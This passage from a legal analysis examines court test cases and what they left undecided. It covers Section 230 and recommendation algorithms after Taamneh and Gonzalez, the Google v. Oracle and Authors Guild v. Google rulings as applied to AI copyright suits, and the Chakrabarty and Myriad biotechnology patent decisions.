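On 18 May 2023 the Court ruled unanimously for the companies in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Justice Clarence Thomas took the meaning of "aids and abets" from the common law. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) summarises this as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrongdoing. Running a service that ISIS used as everyone else did was not enough. The recommendation algorithms made no difference, because they matched any content with any user likely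 to view it. Nor had the family alleged that ISIS used the platforms to plan the nightclub attack. Thomas warned that too broad a rule could make "ordinary merchants" liable for any misuse of their goods, in a passage quoted in Truth on the Market's *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023).

This left little of Gonzalez. According to Covington's *The US Supreme Court Punts on Section 230 in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family's lawyers had conceded that their allegations were materially identical to those against Twitter, so their claim about recommendations failed for the same reason. They had also alleged that Google shared advertising revenue with ISIS, but the Ninth Circuit had rejected that claim and they had not asked the Supreme Court to review it. Section 230 is a defence, so it matters only if the plaintiffs have a viable claim. In a three-page unsigned opinion, the Court declined to decide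 how the statute applied to a complaint with "little, if any, plausible claim for relief", as quoted in ABA Journal's *SCOTUS sidesteps Section 230 case after absolving Twitter of liability*. It cancelled the Ninth Circuit's judgment and told that court to reconsider the case in light of Taamneh.

Cancelling the judgment did not reopen the question in the Ninth Circuit, because an earlier decision there, Dyroff, still bound the circuit's judges. In that case, which concerned an email alerting a website's user to a post about where to buy heroin, the court held that Section 230 covers recommendations.

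Taamneh did set binding precedent, but on the question of when a company that offers a general service is responsible for what a terrorist does with it. Companies that supply AI models or computing power may find its reasoning useful. But in Garcia, the aiding-and-abetting claim against Google survived because Megan Garcia alleged that Google knew of the danger and tailored its help to Character Technologies. Such conduct is much closer to culpable participation than running a service that anyone can use.

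### What appeals courts have done about recommendations since 2023

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed briefs in both cases. It predicted in *Supreme Court Rules in Two Major Social Media Cases* that the Court would "eventually have to answer" the questions it had avoided. Appeals courts have since given conflicting answers.

Tawainna Anderson's ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of it to her. In August 2024, the Third Circuit held in *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok Inc* (2024) that Section 230 did not protect the recommendation because it was TikTok's "own expressive activity". The judges relied on Moody v. NetChoice, a Supreme Court decision from that July about state laws restricting how platforms moderate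 content. The Court had reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it chooses how to display other people's posts. But the majority in Moody never addressed Section 230, as AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* points out.

McBrien's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (2024) argued that the panel was right to allow a claim about TikTok's own design but had misused the First Amendment. The criticism seems sound. A newspaper editor who chooses which readers' letters to print expresses a judgment and also publishes other people's writing, so the same choice could come under both the First Amendment and Section 230. The full Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 2024, as Delehanty (2024) noted for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had supported TikTok's request.

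The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, reached the opposite result in 2025. In M.P. v. Meta, the daughter of the Reverend Clementa Pinckney alleged that Facebook helped radicalise Dylann Roof, who murdered her father and eight other people in a Charleston church in 2015. The court held that prioritising content is part of publishing and that Section 230 therefore barred the claims. Goldman, in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*, called the ruling "flatly inconsistent" with Anderson.

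The court also held that the claims failed on causation, according to Midpage's *M.P. v. Meta Platforms*. This made the case a poor candidate for Supreme Court review, because Pinckney's daughter would have lost even if the justices had agreed with her about Section 230. Meta (2025) set out both grounds in its brief opposing review, and the justices did not take the case.

In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit followed its own precedent in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) and upheld the dismissal of claims that Facebook had spread content inciting violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Judge Marsha Berzon agreed only because precedent required it. According to the Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*, she would otherwise have limited "publisher" to traditional activities, such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content, and excluded recommending it. She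 urged the full court to reconsider its precedents. *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026) reported that in June Meta opposed the plaintiffs' request for a rehearing.

The Ninth Circuit had a second opportunity in August, when Meta and other companies appealed a Section 230 ruling in the combined addiction suits. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), the court held that it had no jurisdiction until the lower court finished the case. So about 2,400 suits went ahead without an appeals ruling on whether Section 230 barred them (Stanciuc, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, 2026).

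New York's highest court came closest to repeating Gonzalez. In 2022 Payton Gendron murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo. Survivors and victims' relatives sued social media companies, alleging that features designed to be addictive had helped radicalise him. In 2025 an intermediate court held that Section 230 protected the companies' recommendation algorithms, according to a summary on Mondaq. On 23 November 2026 the New York Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal by four votes to three, but on a different ground for Meta, Google and Reddit. It held that the murders were not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how they designed their platforms (Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). It left the Section 230 dismissal in place for Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan because the complaints had not identified any addictive features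 of their services.

The majority opinion is only six paragraphs long. Goldman (2026) points out in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that a footnote limits it to "the unusual facts of this case", in which the features allegedly harmed the killer rather than the people suing. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, wrote that she had "little doubt" a plaintiff could link a platform's design to harm to young users' mental health. Her opinion may help families who sue over a child's own use of an app or chatbot. OpenAI is more likely to cite the majority's reasoning in the suit over the Florida State University shooting, where the victims were not the users.

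### The Java code in Google v. Oracle

When Google built the Android phone system, it wanted programmers who knew Java to be able to write apps for it. Java comes with a library of ready-made tasks. A programmer who needs the larger of two numbers can type a short command, java.lang.Math.max, and the library does the comparison. "Declaring code" gives each task its name and place in the library, and "implementing code" carries the task out. Google wrote its own implementing code but copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code so that the commands programmers already knew would also work on Android (Midpage, *Google LLC v. Oracle America*, 2021). Oracle, which had bought Java's creator, Sun, sued Google in 2010.

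The central question was whether declaring code could be copyrighted. US copyright does not extend to a "method of operation", and Google argued that declaring code was one because programmers used it to operate the library. Oracle replied that Sun had made creative choices in naming and organising the tasks. The answer mattered to the whole industry because software companies often copy one another's interfaces to make their programs work together.

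Judge William Alsup, who later ruled in Bartz, held that copyright did not protect the material. The Federal Circuit, which heard the appeal because Oracle's suit had also included patent claims, reversed him. A jury then found that Google's copying was fair use, and the Federal Circuit rejected that result too. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Google LLC v. Oracle Am., Inc* (2021) quotes a passage in which the court found "nothing fair" in copying protected code word for word to do the same job in a rival product.

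Google asked the Supreme Court to review both rulings. In *Google LLC v. Oracle*, decided in April 2021, Justice Stephen Breyer assumed "for argument's sake" that the code was copyrightable and held, for a six-to-two majority, that Google's use was fair. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Google v. Oracle*, Breyer said he left copyrightability undecided because technology and business were changing rapidly and the Court should answer no more than necessary.

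A court can assume the answer to a legal question only when that answer would not change who wins. In Oracle, the justices found that Google's copying was fair use, so Google would win whether or not copyright protected the code. If they had found the copying unfair, they would have had to decide whether the code was protected. In Gonzalez, Google would likewise win with or without Section 230. A court needs only one good reason to rule for a defendant, but to rule for a plaintiff it must reject every defence the defendant has preserved. In the Ross appeal, the Third Circuit could rule for Thomson Reuters only by deciding both that the headnotes were original and that Ross's use of them was unfair.

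The justices may also have been unable to agree on what copyright covers. In 1996 the Court split four to four in a case about the menu commands of the Lotus spreadsheet program, and a tied vote sets no precedent. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) suggested that there might again have been no clear majority.

Thomas, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, dissented, arguing that skipping the first question had distorted the answer to the second. Breyer had given weight to how closely declaring code is tied to ideas that copyright does not protect, such as the library's organisation. Mossoff argues in *Declaring Computer Code Uncopyrightable with a Creative Fair Use Analysis* that the decision in effect left the code without copyright. This overstates the decision, because fair use still depends on the facts. Breyer stressed that Google had used the code in smartphones, which he treated as a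 different market from the computers on which Java mainly ran. A company that copied the same lines to sell a direct replacement for Java could still lose, but it would be safe if the Court had held that the code had no copyright.

### Oracle's place in the AI cases

AI developers cite Breyer's reasoning that copying can be transformative when it helps people create new products, and that judges should weigh its public benefits against the owner's losses. Copyright owners reply that Breyer was discussing functional code, while novels, songs and news articles are closer to the core of what copyright protects. Judge Bibas accepted a version of that reply in Ross when he declined to apply the intermediate copying cases because they concerned software.

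This dispute is harder to resolve because the Court assumed that declaring code is copyrightable without deciding the question. If copyright barely covers declaring code, fair use was an easy finding and offers little help to a company that copied novels. If declaring code has full protection, the Court excused a commercial rival's word-for-word copying of a valuable work, which gives AI developers a much stronger precedent. Breyer described the code as further from the core of copyright than most programs, which favours the first reading, but the Court's assumption allows either.

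Oracle also affected who decides AI cases. Breyer held that juries settle disputed facts about the copying, while judges decide whether those facts amount to fair use. That made it easier for Bibas to replace the jury trial he had planned in Ross with his own ruling. It also allows Judge Stein and Judge Lee to decide the OpenAI and Concord cases without juries if the important facts are undisputed.

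### Whether the Court was right to wait

At the Gonzalez hearing, Kagan told Schnapper that the justices were "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet" and asked whether any change should come from Congress. Kavanaugh said the Court was "not equipped" to assess the economic damage that Google's supporters predicted. A mistake by the Court would also have been hard to correct, because only Congress or the Court itself can undo its reading of a statute. The Third Circuit's ruling in Anderson, even if wrong, binds federal courts in only a few states.

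The poor quality of Schnapper's argument was probably a better reason to wait than the justices' lack of expertise. Thomas, Alito and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson said at the hearing that his position confused them, and much of it depended on how YouTube happened to make thumbnails. A ruling on when an algorithm's output becomes the company's own content would also have affected chatbots. ChatGPT had been available for less than three months, and no court had examined evidence about such systems.

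Schnapper replied to Kagan that the Court's job was to apply the statute as Congress wrote it, and that if a new practice fell outside the statute, the industry should ask Congress for broader protection. Kagan's suggestion put the burden on the platforms' critics to ask for narrower protection. By not ruling, the Court left the existing appeals decisions in force, and in 2023 those favoured the platforms.

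Since then, whether a family can sue over a recommendation has depended partly on which court hears the case. Anderson's claim could go forward in Pennsylvania, while Pinckney's daughter lost in South Carolina. A company with one nationwide service has to plan for the least favourable court. Juries have also returned large verdicts in social media cases before any final ruling on whether Section 230 permits these suits, and years of trials will have been wasted if the Supreme Court eventually decides that it does not.

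The decision to wait is harder to defend in Oracle, unless the justices had no majority on the question they skipped. The case had been through two trials, the question was mainly one of law, and both sides had argued it fully. Programmers who copy an interface still have to rely on a defence that took Google more than ten years and, according to Thompson (2022), 2,151 trial court docket entries to establish.

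The justices now have less reason to wait on Section 230, because appeals judges have set out the arguments on both sides far more clearly than Schnapper did. In August 2026 Meta asked them to review a Nevada ruling that let the state's attorney general pursue claims that the company had designed its services to addict young people. According to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026), Meta argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment both bar such suits. But the Nevada case has not reached a final judgment, and the Supreme Court often declines to review state cases before that point.

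## Authors Guild v. Google: a judge rejected the settlement, and a ruling followed

While Google was fighting Oracle over Java code, it was also defending a suit over scanned library books, and that suit did end with a ruling on its central question. Authors and publishers sued in 2005 and agreed to settle with Google three years later, but a judge rejected the settlement and the case continued. In 2015 an appeals court held that Google could copy whole books without permission to make them searchable.

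### What Google scanned

Google announced in 2004 that it would scan books from several major research libraries. Its software turned the page images into text and built an index linking each word to every book that contained it. Anyone could search the index for free, see which books contained a word, and read up to three "snippets", strips of text an eighth of a page high. Each library could download digital copies of the books it had supplied. Google had scanned more than 12 million books by 2011 and more than 20 million by 2013. The trial judge, Denny Chin (2013), wrote in *The Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc.* that about 93 per cent of the books were non-fiction and most were out of print.

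Google did not ask the copyright owners for permission to copy their books. In September 2005 the Authors Guild, the largest organisation of authors in the United States, and several individual authors brought a class action against Google. Publishers filed a related suit. Google replied that copying books to build a search index was fair use.

### What the settlement would have set up

In October 2008 the parties announced a settlement worth $125 million. Hundreds of class members objected, and the parties revised it in November 2009. Under the revised agreement, Google would pay at least $45 million to the owners of books it had already scanned, with at least $60 for each book.

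Most of the agreement concerned the future. Google could sell subscriptions to its whole database, sell online access to single books, and run advertisements beside the pages. Owners would get 63 per cent of the revenue through a new Book Rights Registry, which Google would pay $34.5 million to set up. Google needed the owner's consent before showing any text from a book still in print, but it could show and sell the text of an out-of-print book until the owner told it to stop.

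That second default was aimed at orphan works, books whose copyright owners nobody can find or ask for a license. A class settlement, unlike an ordinary contract, binds members who never signed it unless they opt out. The parties used this to treat missing owners' silence as permission. In effect, the settlement would have set a copyright rule for millions of books.

### Why Chin refused

A class settlement in federal court needs the approval of a judge, who must find it "fair, adequate, and reasonable". Courts in New York weigh nine factors, including the risks of going to trial and the reaction of the class. Chin (2011), in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*, found that most of the nine favoured approval. He also accepted that a universal digital library would benefit many people. But about 6,800 class members had opted out, and most of the roughly 500 submissions he received opposed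 the settlement.

The judge divided the agreement into two parts. The payments for past scanning were an ordinary settlement, and the US Department of Justice, which opposed the rest of the agreement, did not object to them. The arrangements for future sales went beyond what a class action can do. The suit was about an index and snippets, and nobody had accused Google of selling books. Google's own lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the company would not have tried to defend selling entire books without permission. The settlement would therefore have given Google a right it could not have won at trial.

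Chin was also troubled by what absent owners would lose. In most class settlements, members who never respond give up a claim to money for past conduct. Here they would also have licensed future uses of their property. One objector's grandfather had published his own memoir, *Dust and Snow*, in 1988 and left the copyright to his three daughters. Google would probably have failed to trace the publisher and treated the book as an orphan, although the family knew who owned it. The parties had little reason to look hard for such owners, since Google could sell the books of those they did not find. Academic authors, many of whom wanted orphan books to be free to all, had different interests from the authors who negotiated the deal.

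Finally, Chin thought that Congress should decide who looks after orphan books and on what terms, even though orphan works bills had failed in 2006 and 2008. France and Germany had also objected to the settlement, and he took this as a further reason to leave the matter to Congress.

The opinion also discusses concerns about monopoly and privacy. Google would have had a licence for orphan books, while a rival that scanned them would have risked statutory damages. But Laboratorium's *Inside Judge Chin's Opinion* (2011), a blog post written on the day of the decision, found that the legal analysis behind the holding, on future acts, took up perhaps five of the opinion's 48 pages. Chin expressly left open whether the settlement would have broken copyright law or international law.

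### What this kind of review can and cannot prevent

Chin's review stopped two private parties from making rules for people who had not taken part. This check exists only for class actions. When the publishers settled their own suit with Google in October 2012, the deal bound only the parties to it and needed no judge's approval.

The check does not protect the public's interest in getting an answer, because none of the nine factors covers whether a settlement would prevent a useful precedent. Chin urged the parties to come back with a version covering only owners who opted in, so he was not rejecting the agreement in order to rule on fair use. The parties tried to negotiate that version, and if they had succeeded, he would probably have approved it and the case would have ended with no decision on scanning. He would probably also have approved a settlement limited to past copying. The Bartz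 settlement was easier to approve partly because it released only past claims.

Chin's decision denied readers a library and left orphan works to Congress, which had already failed twice to deal with them. This is the main objection to the decision, and the loss was real. But he had no way of knowing what the missing owners wanted, and the settlement's whole scheme for orphan books depended on their consent. By approving it, he would have been legislating on the basis of a negotiation between Google and the authors and publishers who happened to sue it.

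### How the case lost its class

The new talks failed, and in May 2012 Chin certified a class of authors. The authors sought statutory damages. At the ordinary minimum of $750 a work, every million books in the class would have added $750 million to Google's potential liability. Google appealed the certification.

In July 2013 the Second Circuit cancelled the class certification in *Authors Guild Inc., et al. v. Google Inc* (2013). The judges wanted Chin to rule on fair use first, because his answer might make the questions about the class irrelevant. They added that Google's argument that many authors benefited from the project and opposed the suit "may carry some force". Google could now seek a ruling while facing only three authors, although they could ask for a class again if Google lost. In Bartz, by contrast, Anthropic faced a certified class when it settled.

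Chin ruled for Google on 14 November 2013. The parties did not dispute the facts. He called the use "highly transformative" because Google had turned the text of the books into an index for finding them and into data that scholars could use to study how language had changed. The authors appealed.

### The 2015 decision

Judge Pierre Leval wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015). In a 1990 law review article, he had argued that fair use depends heavily on whether the copying is transformative, and the Supreme Court adopted the idea in 1994. In the Google opinion, he warned against taking "transformative" too literally, since filming a novel transforms it but the film rights still belong to the author. A copier needs a justification for taking someone else's expression. Google's justification was that its copies gave the public information about the books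 that it could not otherwise get.

The search function was the easy part of the case. Google had to copy each book in full, because a search of a partial copy could miss words that appear in the book. Under the third fair use factor, Leval was less concerned with how much Google had copied than with how much it let the public see, and a search result alone showed none of the text.

Snippets were a harder question because they show the author's words. Leval thought they made search more useful. For example, a reader who wants books about Einstein's theories may find one that uses the name 39 times, and a snippet will show that Einstein is the author's cat. But snippets might also replace the book, so he examined how Google had designed them. Repeating a search always brought up the same three snippets. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, and it showed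 no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems. Researchers hired by the authors' lawyers searched the plaintiffs' books for weeks and recovered less than 16 per cent of the text, in scattered pieces.

Leval conceded that Google would cost authors some sales. A student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can read "1921" in a snippet and never open the biography. But copyright does not cover facts, and the fourth fair use factor requires a significant loss.

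The authors also argued that Google had taken a market from them, and they cited the rejected settlement as evidence that Google would have paid. Leval answered that the settlement would have paid for letting people read large parts of books, which Google's search did not allow. Chin had rejected the settlement because it was too broad, and that breadth also made it useless as evidence.

Leval stated limits to the holding. Snippets were fair use "at least as snippet view is presently designed". A search tool that revealed 16 per cent of a book in one coherent block "would raise a very different question". If Google had made its digital copies available to the public, the authors' claim "would be strong". He called the authors' argument that hackers could steal the scans theoretically sound, but they had no evidence of weak security. Even with a transformative purpose, copying would not be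 fair use if the copier put a real substitute for the book on the market.

The Authors Guild asked the Supreme Court to take the case in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015), and the justices declined in April 2016. The Second Circuit's decision therefore still binds every federal trial judge in that circuit.

### If Chin had approved the settlement

Even without the Google ruling, some law on digital copying would exist. Before 2011, the Ninth Circuit had twice allowed search engines to show thumbnail copies of photographs, and the Fourth Circuit had allowed a plagiarism detector to store whole student essays. These decisions would still support developers, but none binds a judge in New York or concerns the copying of millions of books.

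If the judge had approved the settlement, Google would have won neither of its victories. There would probably also be no 2014 Second Circuit decision in favour of HathiTrust, a digital library built from scans that Google had given to its partner libraries. The Authors Guild and others sued HathiTrust in September 2011, after the settlement had collapsed, and the settlement would have released others besides Google. Leval relied heavily on the HathiTrust decision.

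Under the settlement, a private contract would have governed the extraction of information from the books, instead of these rulings. It included a collection of scans for researchers to analyse by computer, but broadly barred them from direct commercial use of what they extracted unless Google and the Registry agreed. Leval, by contrast, held that copyright gives authors no exclusive right to supply the kind of information about their books that Google's search provides. The agreement would also have let Google make "non-display" uses of books, which show the public no text. Nobody in 2009 had reason to ask whether that covered training a chatbot, but Google would have had an argument that it did, which its competitors lacked.

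Under the settlement, readers in the United States could have bought access to millions of out-of-print books from the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, except those that owners withdrew. Books in print would have appeared only with the owner's consent. Today a reader who searches a copyrighted library scan sees only snippets, unless the owner has agreed to more. The HathiTrust decision did allow libraries to give people with print disabilities access to the scans, which the settlement would also have provided.

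Amazon, Microsoft and the Justice Department all opposed the agreement, and if Chin had approved it, an appeals court might have overturned his decision. No one can say how many owners would have withdrawn their books, what Google would have charged, or whether Congress would have stepped in once one company controlled the orphan works. Another company might have scanned books without a licence, been sued, and won much the same ruling as Google did. But its case would have been harder, because the Registry would have provided a working market for licences.

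### Two readings of the ruling in the AI cases

The Authors Guild is also a plaintiff in the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. Judge Stein, who is hearing them, has to follow the 2015 decision, but the two sides disagree about what it decided.

OpenAI treats the ruling as authority for copying books to extract information. Leval approved of Google's ngrams tool, which charts how often a phrase has appeared in books over the centuries. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), training likewise copies books to learn patterns of language that no author owns. The company also uses the decision to defend downloading books from the pirate collection LibGen. Leval judged Google's scanning by its final purpose and did not treat it as a separate use, and OpenAI says this "compels" the same approach to its downloads.

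OpenAI also compares its own figures with the 16 per cent that Leval tolerated. Its expert found text from the plaintiffs' books in 0.00007 per cent of a sample of 20 million chats, or about 14 chats. But that is a share of conversations, while Google's 16 per cent is a share of a book. A better comparison is the longest continuous passage that the plaintiffs' expert extracted from OpenAI's models, about 0.6 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*. That is far less than 16 per cent, but it is well over a thousand words in a row, and Leval had stressed that Google's fragments were tiny and scattered. OpenAI replies that the expert used techniques that do not work in ChatGPT.

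In the news publishers' cases, OpenAI (2026) argues that Browse, ChatGPT's retrieval function, makes fair use of articles by extracting facts from them. The Roosevelt example supports this argument, but the publishers can cite another passage, in which Leval wrote that others may not freely copy and redistribute news reports just because the reports are factual.

Copyright owners read the decision as one about search. In a brief supporting the authors, the Copyright Alliance lists it first among the older cases it says Stein can distinguish. The brief argues that earlier fair use rulings "do not dictate the outcome" of new ones and that the Supreme Court's 2023 Warhol decision has undermined them. The strongest support for this side comes from Leval's own reasoning. He found Google's copying justified because it told people about the books, and Google's results pages linked to shops and libraries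 that had them. A chatbot does not usually direct people to the books it was trained on. Leval also repeated the Supreme Court's warning about borrowing merely to avoid "the drudgery in working up something fresh", which authors can say describes a machine that writes novels after training on theirs.

OpenAI's reading of the decision is stronger on copying. Leval held that a company may copy entire books for a purpose that keeps the copies from the public, and his reasoning is not limited to search engines. The decision helps OpenAI much less on market harm. The Authors Guild (2026) relies on market dilution, which Leval did not have to consider because a search index does not produce books. He also did not have to consider pirated sources, since Google scanned books that the libraries already owned.

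## Genes and cells: Myriad, Moore and the Henrietta Lacks suits

Biotechnology got its most important ruling earlier in its history, and it was far broader than the Google Books ruling, which came ten years after the authors sued. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that inventors can patent human-made living organisms. The later test cases about genes and human tissue settled much less.

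### Why Chakrabarty answered its question

In 1972 the microbiologist Ananda Chakrabarty filed a patent application, owned by General Electric, for a bacterium that could break down several components of crude oil and looked useful for cleaning up oil spills. He had made it by moving four plasmids, pieces of DNA separate from the chromosomes, into a single cell. The examiner allowed his claims to the method of making the bacteria and to a floating material, such as straw, that carried them, but refused the claim to the bacteria themselves, both because they were products of nature and because they were alive. The Patent Office's appeals board disagreed with the first reason but upheld the second, so the only issue left for the courts was whether living things can be patented.

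The patent statute covers any new and useful "manufacture" or "composition of matter". Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for a majority of five, held that those words covered Chakrabarty's bacterium. The relevant distinction, he wrote, was between products of nature, whether living or not, and human inventions. A plant found in the wild cannot be patented, but the bacterium had "markedly different characteristics from any found in nature".

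The government had argued that Congress did not foresee genetic engineering, so the Court should avoid the question and wait for new legislation. Burger replied that inventions are often unforeseeable and that Congress had used broad words for that reason. Outside groups warned that genetic research could spread disease and threaten the human race. Burger thought the Court was "without competence" to weigh such dangers, and noted that the National Institutes of Health had already issued safety guidelines for the research it funded.

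Justice William Brennan's dissent also looked to Congress. Congress had passed special laws to protect new plant varieties in 1930 and 1970, and the second expressly excluded bacteria, so he inferred that it had never meant the general patent statute to cover living things. Both sides agreed that Congress could change the law but disagreed about what the rule should be until it did, much as Justice Kagan and the Gonzalez family's lawyer later disagreed about Section 230. Burger's answer let companies seek patents on man-made organisms immediately.

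The Court had taken a second case, Bergy, about a pure culture of a natural microbe that helped to make an antibiotic, but that case became moot before the decision. The justices therefore did not consider whether separating something from its natural surroundings is enough to make it an invention, and the biotechnology industry had no answer from them for the next 33 years.

### What Myriad had patented

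Myriad Genetics, a Utah company, worked out the location and sequence of two human genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2. The average American woman has a 12 to 13 per cent risk of breast cancer, but certain mutations in these genes raise it to between 50 and 80 per cent, according to the Supreme Court's 2013 opinion in Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics. Myriad patented the genes and sold a test for the mutations.

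A gene is a stretch of DNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides. The cell reads their order to build a protein. Only some parts of a gene, called exons, code for the protein, and other parts, called introns, lie between them. BRCA1 is about 80,000 nucleotides long, but its exons total only about 5,500. To use the gene, a cell copies it into RNA, a related molecule, then cuts out the introns and joins the exons.

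Isolated DNA is a piece that a laboratory has separated from the rest of the chromosome. Its letters are in the same order as in the body, introns included. A laboratory builds complementary DNA, or cDNA, from the cell's edited RNA, so it contains only the exons. If a gene were a magazine story with advertisements between its pages, isolating the DNA would be like tearing those pages out, and making cDNA would be like retyping the story without the advertisements.

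Myriad's patents covered both kinds. One claim covered any isolated piece of BRCA1 DNA at least 15 letters long. Testing a gene requires isolating it, so the patents gave Myriad control over testing as well as the molecules.

### How the case shrank

Myriad's earlier disputes had ended without a ruling on the patents. A University of Pennsylvania laboratory stopped testing after it received a letter from the company. Myriad sued other testers, who settled and agreed to stop. Each settlement strengthened Myriad's position as the only provider.

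The suit that finally tested the patents began in May 2009, when the American Civil Liberties Union and the Public Patent Foundation sued on behalf of 20 plaintiffs, including medical associations, researchers, patients and advocacy groups. The caption of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Association for Molecular Pathology v. PTO* lists them. The plaintiffs wanted a declaration that the patents were invalid, not damages, so Myriad could not end the case simply by paying them.

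The constitutional claims in the Myriad case were the first to drop out. The plaintiffs had also sued the Patent Office, arguing that gene patents violated the First Amendment and exceeded Congress's power to promote science. These arguments had dominated the public debate, but Finnegan's *District Court Hears Oral Arguments in Case Challenging Gene Patent Constitutionality* (2010) reported that the February 2010 hearing turned to the ordinary patent statute. Judge Robert Sweet declared the disputed patent claims invalid under that statute the next month. He dismissed the claims against the Patent Office because courts avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case without them, according to Patent Docs' *Round One Goes to the ACLU* (2010), a post on a patent lawyers' blog.

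Nineteen plaintiffs dropped out of the case because the Federal Circuit held that only Dr Harry Ostrer had standing. Myriad had written to him about his patients' tests, and he said he was able and willing to start testing if the patents were struck down. Myriad still disputed his standing in the Supreme Court, which accepted in a footnote that he had it. If Ostrer had been less definite about his plans, the four-year case might have ended without any ruling on gene patents.

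The three appeals judges wrote separate opinions on the patents themselves. Judge Alan Lourie thought isolated DNA was a new molecule because the laboratory had broken chemical bonds to free it. Judge Kimberly Moore relied partly on the Patent Office's long practice of granting such patents, and admitted that she might have voted differently on "a blank canvas". Judge William Bryson saw no invention in cutting out a sequence that already existed in nature. The US government agreed with Bryson, contrary to the practice of its own Patent Office.

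SCOTUSblog's *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics, Inc* records that the Supreme Court agreed to consider only whether human genes are patentable, and ruled unanimously on 13 June 2013. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Myriad had found an important gene but "did not create anything", so it could not patent isolated DNA. It could patent cDNA, because a technician who makes cDNA "unquestionably creates something new". He rejected the argument that isolating DNA creates a new molecule by breaking chemical bonds, because Myriad was claiming the information in the gene. If the claims had depended on the exact molecule, a rival could have avoided the broadest ones by isolating the gene with one extra base pair.

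This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the half of the ruling that Myriad won. The plaintiffs pointed out that the order of the letters in cDNA also comes from nature, and Thomas conceded "That may be so". He judged isolated DNA by its information but cDNA by its physical form. The compromise still suited much of the industry, since companies that make protein drugs in cultured cells generally work with cDNA, while isolated DNA mattered most for tests. Thomas added, though, that a very short strand of cDNA might have had no introns to remove, in which case it might be no different from natural DNA.

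He then listed what the Court left open. The case did not involve method claims or patents on new uses of knowledge about the two genes, and the Court expressed no opinion on DNA whose natural sequence scientists had altered. In footnotes, it also left open whether cDNA met the other requirements for a patent, and said that companies that had relied on the Patent Office's practice should take their concerns to Congress.

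### Rival tests and a second round of suits

Several laboratories, including Ambry Genetics and Gene by Gene, announced BRCA tests on the day of the ruling. Myriad said that it still held more than 500 valid claims in 24 patents, and in July 2013 it sued both companies. It later became involved in suits with several other testing companies.

Myriad based its new suits on patent claims that the Supreme Court's decision had left unresolved. These covered primers, the short synthetic strands that laboratories use to copy a gene, and methods of comparing a patient's sequence with the normal one. Gene by Gene, one of the first companies to act on the Supreme Court's ruling, settled eight months later, in February 2014, and agreed to stop selling the tests in North America. In March 2014 a federal judge in Utah refused to stop Ambry's sales while its case continued. That December the Federal Circuit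 held that the claims at issue were not eligible for patents, because a primer had the same sequence as natural DNA and comparing two sequences was an abstract idea. Myriad settled with its remaining rivals in early 2015.

These suits produced more case law than the settlements of the 1990s, because Myriad appealed after losing its request for an order against Ambry. The challenged claims in the original patents came from applications filed in the mid-1990s and were already within about three years of expiring when the Supreme Court ruled.

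### Prices, access and investment

Before the ruling, Myriad charged up to about $4,000 for full testing. Gene by Gene offered its test for $995 on the day the Court ruled, and in 2015 the start-up Color Genomics began selling a test of 19 genes, including both BRCA genes, for $249. The ruling allowed these companies into the market, but it was only part of the reason prices fell. New sequencing machines were also making it much cheaper to read DNA, and Color could not have offered its test at that price with the methods of the 1990s.

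The ruling's effect on access is harder to measure because the actress Angelina Jolie had written in the *New York Times* a month earlier about her BRCA1 mutation and double mastectomy. The health economists Sunita Desai and Anupam Jena later found that BRCA testing among insured American women rose by 64 per cent in the 15 working days after the article appeared. A change in the number of tests after June 2013 is therefore weak evidence of the ruling's effect. The clearest gain for patients was the ability to have a second laboratory check a result, which Myriad's monopoly had prevented.

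Myriad also kept an advantage that the ruling did not affect, the largest collection of data on BRCA variants. Many of these variants are rare, so a laboratory needs records of many patients to tell whether one is dangerous. The collection was private because Myriad had stopped contributing its findings to the main public database in 2004. Rivals and researchers began pooling their own results in a public archive, ClinVar.

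Studies of gene patents generally suggest that the ruling freed less research than its supporters had hoped. The economists Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams compared genes in successful and rejected patent applications and found that patents had, on average, no measurable effect on later research or product development. Williams had earlier found that the genomics company Celera's contractual restrictions on its sequence data reduced later research and product development by roughly 20 to 30 per cent. Control of data may therefore have held back other scientists more than patents did, which fits the history of Myriad's database.

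Neither study measures how much the prospect of a patent encourages a company to make the first discovery. The law professor David Taylor surveyed 475 venture capital and private equity investors and found that about three-quarters considered patent eligibility important when deciding whether to invest. What investors think they would do may differ from what they have done. The survey answers also cannot separate the effect of Myriad from that of *Mayo v. Prometheus*, a 2012 decision that made it hard to patent the link between a patient's blood measurements and the right treatment. Companies that develop diagnostic tests usually complain about both decisions, and bills to undo them have been before Congress for years.

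### Moore and the ownership of cells

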